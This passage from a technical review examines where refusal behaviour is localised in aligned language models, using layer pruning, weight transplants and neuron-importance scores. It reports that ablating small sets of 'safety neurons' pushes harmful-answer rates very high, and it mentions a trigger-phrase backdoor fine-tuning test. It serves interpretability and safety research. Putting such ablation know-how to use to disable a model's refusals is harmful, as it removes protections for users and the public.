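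The procedure starts from the rough range and extends it one layer at a time. With $\alpha$ above 1, adding a layer that contributes to safety should make the model refuse more of the harmless questions. Adding an unrelated layer should make it refuse fewer, because amplifying other processing dilutes safety's share. The upper edge is the layer at which refusals peak. With $\alpha$ below 1, both effects reverse, and the upper edge is the layer at which refusals are lowest. The procedure adjusts the lower edge in the same way.

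Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant close to 1 can still change the layer a great deal. For Phi-3 the researchers used $\alpha = 0.8$, which is a large intervention when applied to five or ten layers. What an attention head adds to the stream passes through two weight matrices, so it shrinks to 0.64 of its former size. The MLP in Phi-3 multiplies the outputs of two matrices and passes the product through a third, so its contribution shrinks to roughly half ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). The attention scores also shrink to 0.64 of their former size, which spreads each head's attention more evenly over the prompt.

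The dilution argument is also the less convincing half of the method. Refusals could peak because the new layer has nothing to do with safety, or because the model now has so many distorted layers that it no longer answers properly. The number of refusals alone can't tell these explanations apart, and if the second is right, the peak shows how much distortion the model tolerates.

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports the following final ranges. Relative depth is the layer number, as given in the paper, divided by the model's total number of layers.

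| Chat model | Safety layers | Total layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6–12 | 32 | 0.19–0.38 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6–14 | 32 | 0.19–0.44 |
| Gemma-2B | 6–11 | 18 | 0.33–0.61 |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 32 | 0.34–0.47 |

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* describes these layers as in the middle of the model, but in both Llama models the whole band lies in the first half and starts in the first quarter. In Llama-2-7B, the band overlaps with the pruning result at layer 6. The two studies' layer numbers are closer than the words "early" and "middle" suggest, although most of the layers they identify are different.

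### What the replication found

Li and colleagues repeated the first step on all four models with the original questions and then with nine new sets of harmful questions. The three phases reappeared every time, in closely corresponding places. Li and colleagues used the same 100 harmless questions throughout, so the test shows that the curves don't depend on the choice of harmful questions, but not whether they depend on the choice of harmless ones. They judged the match from the shape of the curves and didn't measure how far the phases moved.

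The second step went much less well. Li and colleagues retested only the upper edge and kept the lower edge they had first set from the angle curves. They used the original over-refusal questions and two sets of the same size from OR-Bench, drawn equally from its ten categories.

| Chat model | Reported upper edge | What the replication found |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14 | Peaks at 16, 20, 24 and 29, depending on the questions; several peaks on each new set |
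| Llama-3-8B | 12 | Peaks at 13, 16 and 28, depending on the questions |
| Gemma-2B | 11 | Curve too smooth on the original questions to place an edge |
| Phi-3-mini | 15 | Minimum apparently at the last layer on the original questions; none found on the new sets |

For Llama-3, the peak at layer 13 is close to the published edge, and the one at layer 16 is not far from it. If the peak at layer 28 were the edge, though, the band would run from layer 6 to layer 28 and cover most of the network. For Llama-2, the candidates run from the middle of the network almost to the end. The procedure also assumes that the safety layers form one unbroken band and that adding layers beyond it always lowers the count. Several peaks on one set of questions contradict that assumption.

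### Scoring the rescaled models

Part of the failure could come from how the two groups counted refusals. The original evaluation code wasn't available, so Li and colleagues built two replacements. One checked answers against a list of refusal phrases for each model, taken from the original paper and extended with others they found. The other gave GPT-4 the question and the start of the answer and asked whether the model had followed the instruction, refused or done something unclear.

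One of the researchers then labelled 100 answers per model by hand. The table shows how well each method agreed with these labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Chat model | Phrase list | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.87 | 0.94 |

GPT-4 did better for every model, so Li and colleagues used it to compare the sets of questions. But neither method reproduced the published number of refusals for Llama-2 before rescaling. Both methods agreed almost perfectly with the human labels on that model, so scoring alone probably doesn't explain the mismatch. The two groups may have used different prompt formats or generation settings, or counted borderline answers differently. For Llama-3, the curve for the upper edge also differed in magnitude from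 the published one.

The human labels came from the unscaled models, so nobody checked GPT-4's scoring on the scaled models, which matter most here. A model with ten amplified layers may refuse in unusual words, repeat itself or drift off the subject. GPT-4 could label some of these answers "unclear", and the researchers show how much the counts would change if all unclear answers were refusals. But GPT-4 was given only the start of each answer, so an answer that starts normally and falls apart later would still look fine.

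It therefore seems reasonable to keep the rough band from the angle curves but not its exact edges. The edges matter because the paper proposes freezing the band during later training, and moving the upper edge in Llama-2 from layer 14 to layer 29 would also freeze nearly the whole second half of the network.

### Damage and location

Both tests alter more than the layers they are meant to study. Write $F_k(h)$ for everything that layer $k$ adds when it receives the stream $h$. If a researcher removes layer $m$, the stream after the last layer changes by

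$$h_L - h'_L = F_m(h_{m-1}) + \sum_{k=m+1}^{L}\left(F_k(h_{k-1}) - F_k(h'_{k-1})\right)$$

where the primed vectors come from the pruned model. The first term is what layer $m$ itself used to write. The sum is what all the later layers now do differently because their input has changed. In a 32-layer model counted from 0, removing layer 4 disturbs the input of 27 later layers, while removing layer 28 disturbs the input of three. Pruning charges all of this to the missing layer, which builds in a tendency to find that early layers matter. Rescaling has the same problem, because a change in layer 6 reaches everything above it.

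Other abilities should show the same tendency. Zhao and colleagues cite work showing that models often lose little general performance when deeper layers are removed, and they note that models need some early layers to understand the prompt at all. They treat the first finding as support for the idea that layers contribute unequally to safety, but we would expect it just as much if early layers mattered for nearly everything, including refusal.

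Refusal may also break before fluency does. Retraining on harmless data can erode refusal while the model still answers well, which suggests that refusal is one of the more fragile things a chat model learns. A pruned model that writes fluent harmful answers may therefore have suffered only moderate, nonspecific damage. Experiments by Mohammad and Bayazıt make this somewhat plausible. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a harm direction at layer 4 lowered refusals of jailbreaks far less than removing one in the middle layers. They used a different model and looked only at the last token, but if removing early layers has a large effect and removing a harm direction from them has a small one, much of what is lost with those layers may not be specific to harm.

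Zhou and colleagues found that equalising the attention weights of one head in layer 2 of Llama-2-7B-chat greatly weakened refusal but had little effect on reading and reasoning. This change is much smaller than deleting a layer, and it also points to the early part of the same model. Its effect also passes through all the later layers, so the finding supports the pruning result but doesn't remove the doubt about it.

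### Controls that would tell them apart

The simplest control is to test the model's other abilities with the same layer removed. A researcher could ask the pruned model what a request is about and, separately, whether it could cause harm. If the model answers both correctly but no longer refuses, the missing layer helped turn recognition into refusal. If it can identify the topic but not the harm, the layer helped it recognise harm. If it fails at both, the loss of refusal is weak evidence about the layer's role in safety.

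Early and late removals should also be compared when they raise the model's loss on ordinary text by the same amount. For example, removing layer 4 may raise that loss as much as removing five layers near the end. If both removals weakened refusal equally, layer 4 would have no special role in refusal. If removing layer 4 weakened refusal far more, general damage to the model would be a poor explanation for the difference.

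Instead of deleting a layer's contribution, a researcher can replace it with its average over many harmless prompts. This keeps the stream close to its usual range and removes only what was specific to the prompt. To measure the first term of the equation alone, the researcher can remove the layer's contribution and hold every later layer's contribution at its value from the intact run. The difference between that result and the result of ordinary pruning is the knock-on effect.

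Token position also matters. An experiment could directly test whether the pruning and angle results describe two stages of the same process by skipping layers 4 to 6 only at the request tokens, and then only at the template tokens after them. If refusal disappeared in the first case but survived in the second, that would mean early layers process the request before any sign of harm appears at the last token.

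When rescaling a band of layers, the natural comparison is to multiply another band of the same width by the same constant. The researcher would also need to check whether the answers remain coherent and whether the model starts refusing innocent questions that contain no alarming words. If scaling the band up raises refusals, scaling it down should lower them. If both changes lower refusals, distortion is the more likely cause.

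None of these controls shows whether safety training put anything into the layer. To test this, a researcher can replace the layer with the matching one from the base model, which keeps the network at full depth. The later layers then receive nearly their usual input, and any refusal that disappears depended on what training changed in that layer.

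## Comparing and transplanting weights between aligned and base models

If safety training put something into a layer, it did so by changing the layer's weights. Researchers describe the change in each weight matrix by the weight difference:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

### How much each layer changed

To compare layers, researchers usually reduce each difference to its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Some matrices have larger entries than others to begin with, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, divide by the norm of the original weights:

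$$r(W) = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}} \rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{base}} \rVert + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the original matrix has a norm of 50 and the difference has a norm of 0.5, the relative change is about 1%.

Chen and colleagues gave safety training to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and a similar Llama model. The relative change in weights was largest in deeper layers, in the two MLP matrices that expand the vector. The attention matrices and the MLP matrix that writes back to the residual stream changed much less. The training included a temporary classifier that read the last layer and predicted whether the model should refuse. The researchers think this classifier caused the pattern. Another training method might therefore change other layers.

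### Large changes with small effects

The norm of a weight difference can't show which directions the model's activations use, so a large change can have less effect than a small one. Changing a matrix by $\Delta W$ changes its output for an input $x$ by $\Delta W x$. Suppose that one change adds 10 times the input's second coordinate to the output and another adds 0.5 times its first coordinate. For the input (1, 0), the first change has no effect and the second changes the output by 0.5, although the first change's norm is 20 times as large.

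In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a compact correction to them. LoRA changed the weights more in most layers but had less effect on both jailbreaks and maths performance. Full training reduced the jailbreak success rate from 40.05% to 0.05% and a maths score from 71.2 to 60.4, while LoRA reduced them to 7.80% and 70.2. Mou and colleagues explain this by showing that LoRA's corrections respond to input directions nearly perpendicular to those that the original weights mainly use.

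A weight difference also includes everything else that training changed, such as chat formatting and general helpfulness. Activation comparisons have a related problem. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) points out that researchers usually run the aligned model with a chat template and the base model on plain text, so the comparison partly measures the template. The paper proposes using the same template for both models and subtracting the activation shift on control prompts. Weight differences can't be corrected this way because they don't depend on the prompt.

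### Moving weights into the base model

To test which weight changes matter, Zong and colleagues copied chosen weights from an aligned model into its base model and counted how often the hybrid refused. In the Qwen pair, they copied weights from RealSafe-R1-7B into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has 28 layers. In the Llama pair, they copied weights from saferlhf_ultra_sft into Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. Layer numbers start at 0.

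They took harmful prompts from three benchmarks and kept 30 from each that the aligned model refused and the base model answered. Copying no weights should therefore give about 0 refusals per benchmark, and copying all of them about 30. For a larger check on the Qwen pair, they wrote new prompts and filtered them the same way to get 100. The table gives the number of refusals.

| Transplanted weights | Qwen: TwinPrompt / SGXSTest / AdvBench (of 30) | Qwen: larger check (of 100) | Llama: TwinPrompt / SGXSTest / AdvBench (of 30) |
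|---|---|---|---|
| All attention | 5 / 2 / 10 | 8 | 5 / 0 / 0 |
| All MLP | 19 / 17 / 27 | 61 | 21 / 4 / 17 |
| First half of layers | 8 / 11 / 10 | 24 | 18 / 2 / 10 |
| Second half of layers | 9 / 11 / 18 | 44 | 0 / 2 / 0 |

MLP weights transferred more refusal than attention weights in every comparison. This fits the earlier finding by Zhou and colleagues that Llama-2-7B-chat refused almost as reliably when given its base model's attention weights. *SafeEvo* (2026) proposes a training method that changes only selected MLP neurons.

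But the comparison involves unequal numbers of weights. In the Qwen architecture, the MLPs have about seven times as many weights as attention, so the MLPs of four layers have about as many as the attention parts of all 28. Zong and colleagues also transplanted the MLPs four layers at a time. In the larger check, these blocks gave between 4 and 13 refusals each, compared with 8 for all the attention weights, so attention did about as well as a typical MLP block of about the same size.

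Neither part accounts for all the refusals. In the larger check, the two hybrids together refused at most 69 of the 100 prompts, so at least 31 refusals seem to need both sets of weights, or weights that neither transplant included, such as the embeddings. The same seems true of at least 26 of 30 refusals on SGXSTest in the Llama pair.

Transplanting the aligned MLP weights also transferred over-refusal. The Qwen hybrid with all the aligned MLPs refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, while the attention hybrid refused 2. The researchers had filtered these prompts too, so 33% is not a rate to expect in ordinary use.

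### Do layers 8 to 11 come first?

The main claim about depth concerns the third block, layers 8 to 11. The table shows how many of 30 prompts the base model refused when it received only one MLP block from the aligned model.

| Pair and benchmark | 0–3 | 4–7 | 8–11 | 12–15 | 16–19 | 20–23 | 24–27 | 28–31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TwinPrompt | 2 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | – |
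| Qwen, SGXSTest | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | – |
| Qwen, AdvBench | 4 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zong and colleagues then ran a greedy search for each row. At each step, the search adds the remaining block that produces the most refusals in combination with those already added, until all the blocks are in. Ties go to the block that gives more safe answers that aren't refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches.

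The table supports the third block less strongly than that suggests. The block never leads by more than one refusal. On SGXSTest it ties with four other blocks in the Qwen pair and with every other block in the Llama pair, so it won on the tie-break both times. In the larger check it gave 13 refusals out of 100, compared with 11 for layers 20 to 23. If the two counts vary independently, the standard error of that difference is about 4.6, more than twice the difference.

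Zong and colleagues also sampled the models' answers at a temperature of 0.6, so the same model can refuse a prompt in one run and answer it in the next. One of their tests happens to measure this noise. They tested the Qwen hybrids on 30 harmless OR-Bench prompts, adding blocks in the order that each of the three searches had found. All three orders end with the same hybrid, which has every aligned MLP, but it refused 3 prompts at the end of two orders and 6 at the end of the third.

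Sampling also makes the baseline of zero refusals uncertain. The filter kept prompts that the base model answered once, but the model might refuse some of them on a second try. The paper doesn't report a second run of the unmodified base model, so a transplanted block with 2 or 3 refusals may not have transferred any refusal behaviour.

Still, layers 8 to 11 probably do have a slight advantage when transplanted alone. They came first in all four searches that had a clear winner. If every block were equally likely to win, one block would win all four about once in 450 times. But this is far from showing that refusal is concentrated in those layers.

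Transplanting half the network shows the same pattern. In the Qwen pair, the second half gave 44 refusals in the larger check and the first half gave 24, even though layers 8 to 11 are in the first half. Deeper layers transferred more refusal in total, which agrees loosely with the weight changes that Chen and colleagues measured in the same base model after different safety training. In the Llama pair, the first half gave more refusals than the second, with 18 against 0 on TwinPrompt and 10 against 0 on AdvBench.

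One possible reason is that a transplanted late layer receives its input from base-model layers, which may not supply the signals it learned to use. This affects early layers less. The Llama pair is also less closely matched. Zong and colleagues describe its aligned model as a fine-tuned version of the instruct variant of Llama-3.1-8B, so the transplanted difference would include Meta's general chat training. A useful control would be to transplant the same layers from a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse.

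### Blocks that work only together

In the Llama pair, the eight blocks gave a total of 3 refusals on TwinPrompt individually, but 21 together. On AdvBench, the figures were 1 and 17. When measured in refusals, the blocks' combined effect is larger than the sum of their individual effects.

The effects of the transplanted blocks might still add up inside the model. Suppose a base model's log-odds of refusing a prompt are −5 and each of eight blocks from the aligned model raises them by 1. With any one block, the model still almost never refuses, but with all eight, the log-odds reach 3 and it almost always refuses. Measuring the log-odds for each hybrid would show whether the blocks interact or whether their separate effects simply add up to pass a threshold.

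Zong and colleagues emphasise more the cases where adding an aligned block reduces refusal, which happened in five of the six searches. In the larger check, refusals rose from 13 to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64 as the search added blocks, then fell to 61 with the last one. A fall of three is well within the noise. The search also picks the best candidate at every step, which favours lucky results, whereas the hybrid with all the blocks involves no such selection. The falls from 24 to 19 on TwinPrompt (Qwen) and from 8 to 4 on SGXSTest (Llama) are larger, but each was measured on only 30 prompts.

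The order in which the search adds blocks also does not reliably rank them by importance. In the Llama pair, layers 20 to 23 came last on TwinPrompt, but adding them raised refusals from 12 to 21, the largest gain of any step. They also came last on AdvBench, where they raised refusals from 12 to 17. On SGXSTest, adding the same block caused the fall from 8 to 4.

The results within the third block don't make the location much clearer. In the Qwen pair, layer 8 gave more refusals (3, 5 and 6) than layer 9, 10 or 11 on all three benchmarks, but layers 8 and 10 together gave 7, 0 and 3. Adding layer 10 to layer 8 therefore cut refusals on SGXSTest from five to zero, which looks more like noise than a stable interaction.

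### Predicting where training will make changes

Restoring a model's earlier weights tests whether it needs the changes that training made. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on ordinary tasks and then restored five neighbouring layers at a time to their earlier weights. They call a layer critical if restoring the group around it greatly increases the loss on the new task. They then tried to predict the critical layers from the chat model before fine-tuning.

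Their prediction uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same set of prompts. Let $X$ and $Y$ contain the two layers' activations at the last token, with one row per prompt and the average row subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert\, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert}$$

A CKA of 1 means the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and scale. Liu and colleagues average each layer's CKA with its two neighbours on either side. A low average means the representation is changing quickly at that depth, which happens between layers 8 and 14 in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

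The layers where representations change fastest were usually the critical ones. The rank correlation between average CKA and loss ranged from −0.84 to −0.88 for Llama-2-7B-Chat on five datasets, and from −0.51 to −0.97 across all five chat models. Neighbouring groups share four of their five layers, so these correlations rest on fewer independent measurements than there are layers.

For the Llama-2-7B base model, however, the correlation ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. The method therefore works for chat models that someone is about to retrain, but there is little reason to think it can predict which layers safety training will change in a base model.

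It also doesn't measure refusal. The rapid change at layers 8 to 14 appears with maths problems and general questions too, so it can't be specific to safety, although it overlaps with the "safety layers" reported for the same model (6 to 14). In their one safety test, Liu and colleagues trained the model to give harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The rate of harmful answers was 35.0% after normal training, 9.0% when they froze the five layers with the fastest change, and 17.7% when they froze the five with the slowest. Freezing either set helped a good deal, though freezing the fastest-changing layers helped more.

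*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses CKA to try to separate safety-specific change from general change after retraining that weakened refusal. In a 3-billion-parameter model, safety-specific change was up to 2.27 times as large as general change, with a peak at layers 20 to 26. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the peak was at layers 15 to 19 and the ratio was only 1.25 to 1.50, so much of the change was general even at the peak.

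### Does the difference isolate safety?

A transplant copies whole matrices, but the part of the difference that matters for refusal may be much smaller. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into simple pieces, each with one input direction, one output direction and a strength. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it to split the weight differences between a Llama-2-7B model they had trained with direct preference optimisation and its base model. Each difference can have up to 4,096 pieces, but adding only the six strongest from each to the base model brought its rate of harmful answers to within one percentage point of the aligned model's.

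This shows that a few directions per matrix are enough, but those directions were in matrices throughout the network, so the result doesn't single out any layers. It also doesn't show that the directions are specific to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether they are by retraining aligned models on either maths problems or harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each update along the strongest directions of the difference between the aligned and base weights, and compared this with keeping the part along the same number of random directions.

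Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the strongest directions strengthen harmful training and maths training about equally, whereas directions specific to safety should matter more for harmful training. The table shows how much of the full update's effect remained when the researchers kept a quarter of the directions. The percentages are calculated from the paper's scores for maths accuracy and harmfulness, and the maths figures are rough because the scores have only two decimals.

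| Model | Maths gain kept: strongest / random | Harmfulness gain kept: strongest / random |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 35% / 17% | 39% / 20% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 43% / 21% | 46% / 19% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 27% / 18% | 35% / 4% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0% / 14% | 32% / 12% |
| Llama-2 7B | 40% / 30% | 36% / 10% |

The two smallest models support the conclusion well. In the three larger ones, the strongest directions help harmful training more than they help maths, so the difference there may be partly specific to safety. But those directions also preserve much of the maths gain in most of the models, and the results don't suggest that anyone could remove the harmful part of an update without losing useful learning.

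Ponkshe and colleagues also repeated the projection test on ten single layers of Qwen-2.5 1.5B and found that none cleanly separated the two. They then measured how much the main directions of the different updates overlap at each layer in all five models. If safety had its own directions, the alignment and harmful updates should overlap most, since one builds refusal and the other undoes it. That pair did not have the largest overlap at any layer. However, the maths and harmful updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, which could make them overlap regardless of the data.

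## Scoring individual weights and neurons

A single weight matrix in a 7-billion-parameter model can contain tens of millions of weights, and experiments on whole matrices can't show which of them refusal depends on. Researchers can instead give each weight or neuron its own importance score, then look at which layers contain the highest scores.

### Computing the scores

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) took two scores, SNIP and Wanda, from research on pruning, where engineers delete weights that a model can do without. It used them to find the weights that safety needs. SNIP estimates how much the loss on a refusal would change if a weight were zero:

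$$s_{ij} = \left| W_{ij}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|$$

If a weight is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, setting the weight to zero should raise the loss by about 0.1. Like attribution patching, this estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly.

Wanda needs no gradient. It multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the input $X_j$ that the weight acts on:

$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\, \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

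A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 4 scores 2, while a weight of 2 on an input of size 0.1 scores only 0.2.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, score whole neurons, by which they mean a row or column of a weight matrix. (Yiran Zhao is the third first author of that name here.) The score is the change in a layer's output when they silence neuron $n$ on a harmful prompt $x$:

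$$s_n(x) = \lVert h_{\setminus n}(x) - h(x) \rVert_2$$

They call a neuron a safety neuron if it scores highly on every harmful prompt in their collection.

Relevance methods start from an output, such as the logit of refusal tokens minus that of compliance tokens, and trace it back through the network. Integrated gradients (IG) increases the values $a$ from zero to their real size and averages the gradient of the output $F$ along the way:

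$$\mathrm{IG}_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha a)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead passes relevance back one step at a time and divides it among the inputs in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2.

SNIP and the relevance methods measure a component's effect on refusal. Wanda and the neuron-removal score only measure how much a component contributes to processing harmful prompts, including their grammar and topic.

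### From scores to layers

Researchers can turn scores into a profile over layers in two ways. They can add up the scores in each layer $\ell$, or they can count how many members of the top-scoring set $S$ the layer contains:

$$P_\ell = \frac{\sum_{i \in \ell} s_i}{\sum_i s_i}, \qquad C_\ell = \frac{|S \cap \ell|}{|S|}$$

A layer with one weight scoring 10 ranks higher than a layer with five weights scoring 1 each on the first measure, but may rank lower on the second.

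The selection rule can also determine in advance how safety weights are distributed across layers. In the SNIP and Wanda method, as Li and colleagues describe it, the safety region is a fixed share of the weights in each matrix, for example the top 1%. Every layer has the same set of matrices, so every layer supplies the same number of weights, whatever the scores are. The counts can differ between layers only after researchers remove the weights that also score highly on harmless prompts, known as utility weights. The 2024 pruning study found safety and utility weights easier to separate in MLPs than in attention, but this doesn't show that MLPs contain more safety weights.

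### Early neurons, mostly in attention

Zhao and colleagues found that silencing about 0.5% of neurons raised the average rate of harmful answers in Llama-2-7B-Chat from 4.2% to 87.2%. Silencing the same number of random neurons raised it only to 6.0%. The average of MMLU and a maths test fell from 36.5 to 34.8, so the model still worked. The researchers identified harmful answers by keyword, though, so the rise may be overstated.

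To find out which layers these neurons matter in, they silenced the safety neurons in the first few layers, then added more layers step by step. Refusal broke down almost completely once they had silenced those in the first 10 layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B, or the first 16 of Llama-3-8B. When they worked backwards from the last layer, refusal broke down only after they had silenced nearly all the safety neurons. This experiment is biased towards early layers, just as removing whole layers is. Silencing random neurons in the same early layers would have shown how much of the effect comes from this bias.

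In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 77% of the safety neurons were in attention. Zhao and colleagues say this is because attention handles understanding, and recognising a threat depends more on understanding than on stored knowledge.

But the 77% also depends on their cut-offs. According to Li and colleagues, the published code keeps the top 1,000 neurons in each of three attention matrices and the top 2,000 in each of two MLP matrices for every prompt. In Llama-2-7B that is about 24% of the neurons in an attention matrix and 18% of those in an MLP matrix, so an attention neuron is more likely to be kept for every prompt. The two groups' scores are also on different scales, since the fast version measures changes in attention weights for attention neurons and changes in the MLP's output for MLP neurons.

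### Fifty neurons near the output

*Perturbation Probing* (Hongliang Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) found almost the opposite in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. It scored only MLP neurons, so it could not identify any attention components. A neuron here is one hidden unit of an MLP, and its activation $a_n$ sets how much of one column of the matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ the MLP adds to the residual stream.

They ran each harmful prompt twice, once as written and once with its alarming keyword misspelt. Let $d_F$ be the direction in the final residual stream that raises the logits of refusal tokens relative to those of compliance tokens. The score is

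$$I_n = \left(d_F \cdot W_{\text{down}}[:,n]\right)\left(a_n^{\text{misspelt}} - a_n^{\text{original}}\right)$$

The first factor measures how directly the neuron writes towards refusal, and the second measures how much it reacts to the misspelling. The 50 top-scoring neurons, out of 350,208, were all in layers 29 to 35 (counting from 0), the last fifth of the network.

Ablating these neurons reduced the logit gap between refusal and compliance by 64%, while ablating 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%, so the selected neurons matter for the gap. Their depth is less informative, because the score's first factor counts only what a neuron writes directly into the final output direction. An early neuron that works through later layers scores low on it. Liu and colleagues also applied the score to six behaviours such as recalling facts and choosing a language. The selected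 neurons were again in layers 31 to 35, but ablating them had no effect. A late position therefore seems to come partly from the score itself.

The neurons also control the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. Ablating all 50 changed the form of the answer for 80% of 520 harmful prompts. In 57% of cases, a stock refusal became a warning that the request was illegal or unethical, and only three answers counted as compliance. The paper also reports that 12 of 14 refusals flipped to compliance on a smaller set, which is hard to reconcile with three in 520 unless the 12 include warnings.

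*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports a similar gap between two measures. Ablating 0.1% of MLP activations reduced refusals from 90% to 34% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B. A judge's scores for harmful content in the answers rose much less, by an average of 6% across the Llama models and 31% across the Qwen models.

Small changes to the scoring affect which neurons Liu and colleagues find. When they replaced the refusal token in the score with a different one, only 30% of the top 50 neurons stayed the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons that mattered for the first token of a refusal were almost entirely different from those for the second, third or fourth. The method also reduced the gap less in that model than gradient-based scores did (30.2%, compared with 43.4% for IG). In Gemma-2-9B, ablating the selected neurons had no effect.

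The paper compared its selected neurons with the weight changes between the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B. All the changes above its threshold were in attention, and none were in the 50 selected neurons. Safety training may have changed attention so that it uses MLP neurons that already existed. But many MLP changes below the threshold could still add up, and in the Qwen pair that Zong and colleagues studied, which had different safety training, MLP weights transferred more refusal than attention weights.

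### The same score on different prompts

Some of the conflict could come from the choice of prompts, which Li and colleagues varied by using ten sets of them. Their measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the number of components found with every set divided by the number found with at least one:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|S_0 \cap S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_9|}{|S_0 \cup S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_9|}$$

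Suppose three sets of prompts select the weights {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, {1, 2, 3, 4, 6} and {1, 2, 3, 5, 7}. All three sets contain weights 1, 2 and 3, and together they contain seven weights, so the IoU is 3/7, or 0.43. If weights 1 and 2 also matter for harmless prompts, removing them from the sets leaves one shared weight out of five, and the IoU falls to 0.20.

The table gives the range across the models that Li and colleagues tested. NLSR trains a LoRA correction on each set of prompts and keeps the correction's largest entries.

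| Method | What it selects | IoU | IoU without utility components |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Safety neurons | Rows and columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA weights | 0.39 and 0.45 | 0.08 and 0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral-7B | LoRA weights | 0.01 | 0.001 |

(The fourth method in the study, layer rescaling, gave no stable region to compare.)

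Li and colleagues conclude that the methods find dataset-specific patterns and don't reliably identify a fixed safety region. That seems right, but the IoU over ten sets can be low even when any two of them overlap heavily. If each set contains 100 weights, with 80 common to all ten and 20 unique to that set, the union has 80 + 10 × 20 = 280 weights and the IoU is only 0.29, although any two sets share 80% of their weights. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have an IoU of almost zero, so even the lower SNIP figures show that the prompts lead to many of the same weights.

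The result for NLSR in Mistral may have a separate cause. A LoRA correction is the product of two small matrices, and many pairs of matrices give the same product. Two training runs could therefore learn similar corrections but store them in different entries of those matrices.

It is more worrying that removing utility components cut the IoU for the safety neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.62 to 0.16. For the IoU to fall that far, at least 88% of the neurons common to all ten sets must also have been utility neurons. This is hard to reconcile with the small loss of general ability that Zhao and colleagues saw when they silenced their safety neurons. Perhaps a neuron can be very active on harmless prompts without the answers depending on it.

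Similar prompts can also make a region look more stable than it is. Nine of the ten sets came from the same source. When Li and colleagues added the sets one by one for the safety neurons in Llama-3-8B, with utility neurons removed, the ninth of these sets reduced the IoU by 3.3%, while the tenth, from the original study, reduced it by 23.7%.

They then used sets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. SNIP and Wanda tended to select more similar weights when the sets were more similar (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77, from only five categories), but the correlation for safety neurons was weak. Zhao and colleagues found that safety neurons also differ by language, with those for any two of five languages typically overlapping by less than 30%.

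These figures all compare a method with itself on different prompts, so they don't show whether SNIP, Wanda and the neuron method agree with each other. They also don't show that the layers change, because a method can select different weights in the same layers for different prompts. With SNIP and Wanda, the number of weights selected per layer can't change.

### Testing whether the scores are right

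*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for scoring the rows of weight matrices. It tests them by setting whole rows to zero without retraining. If a method's scores are right, removing the lowest-scoring rows should do little damage and removing the highest-scoring rows should do a lot.

They first tested this on ordinary text unrelated to refusal. The table shows the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B after they removed 30% of all rows. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better, and it was 10.6 before any removal. Stability is the rank correlation between scores from 8 text samples and scores from 128.

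| Score | Lowest-scoring rows removed | Highest-scoring rows removed | Stability |
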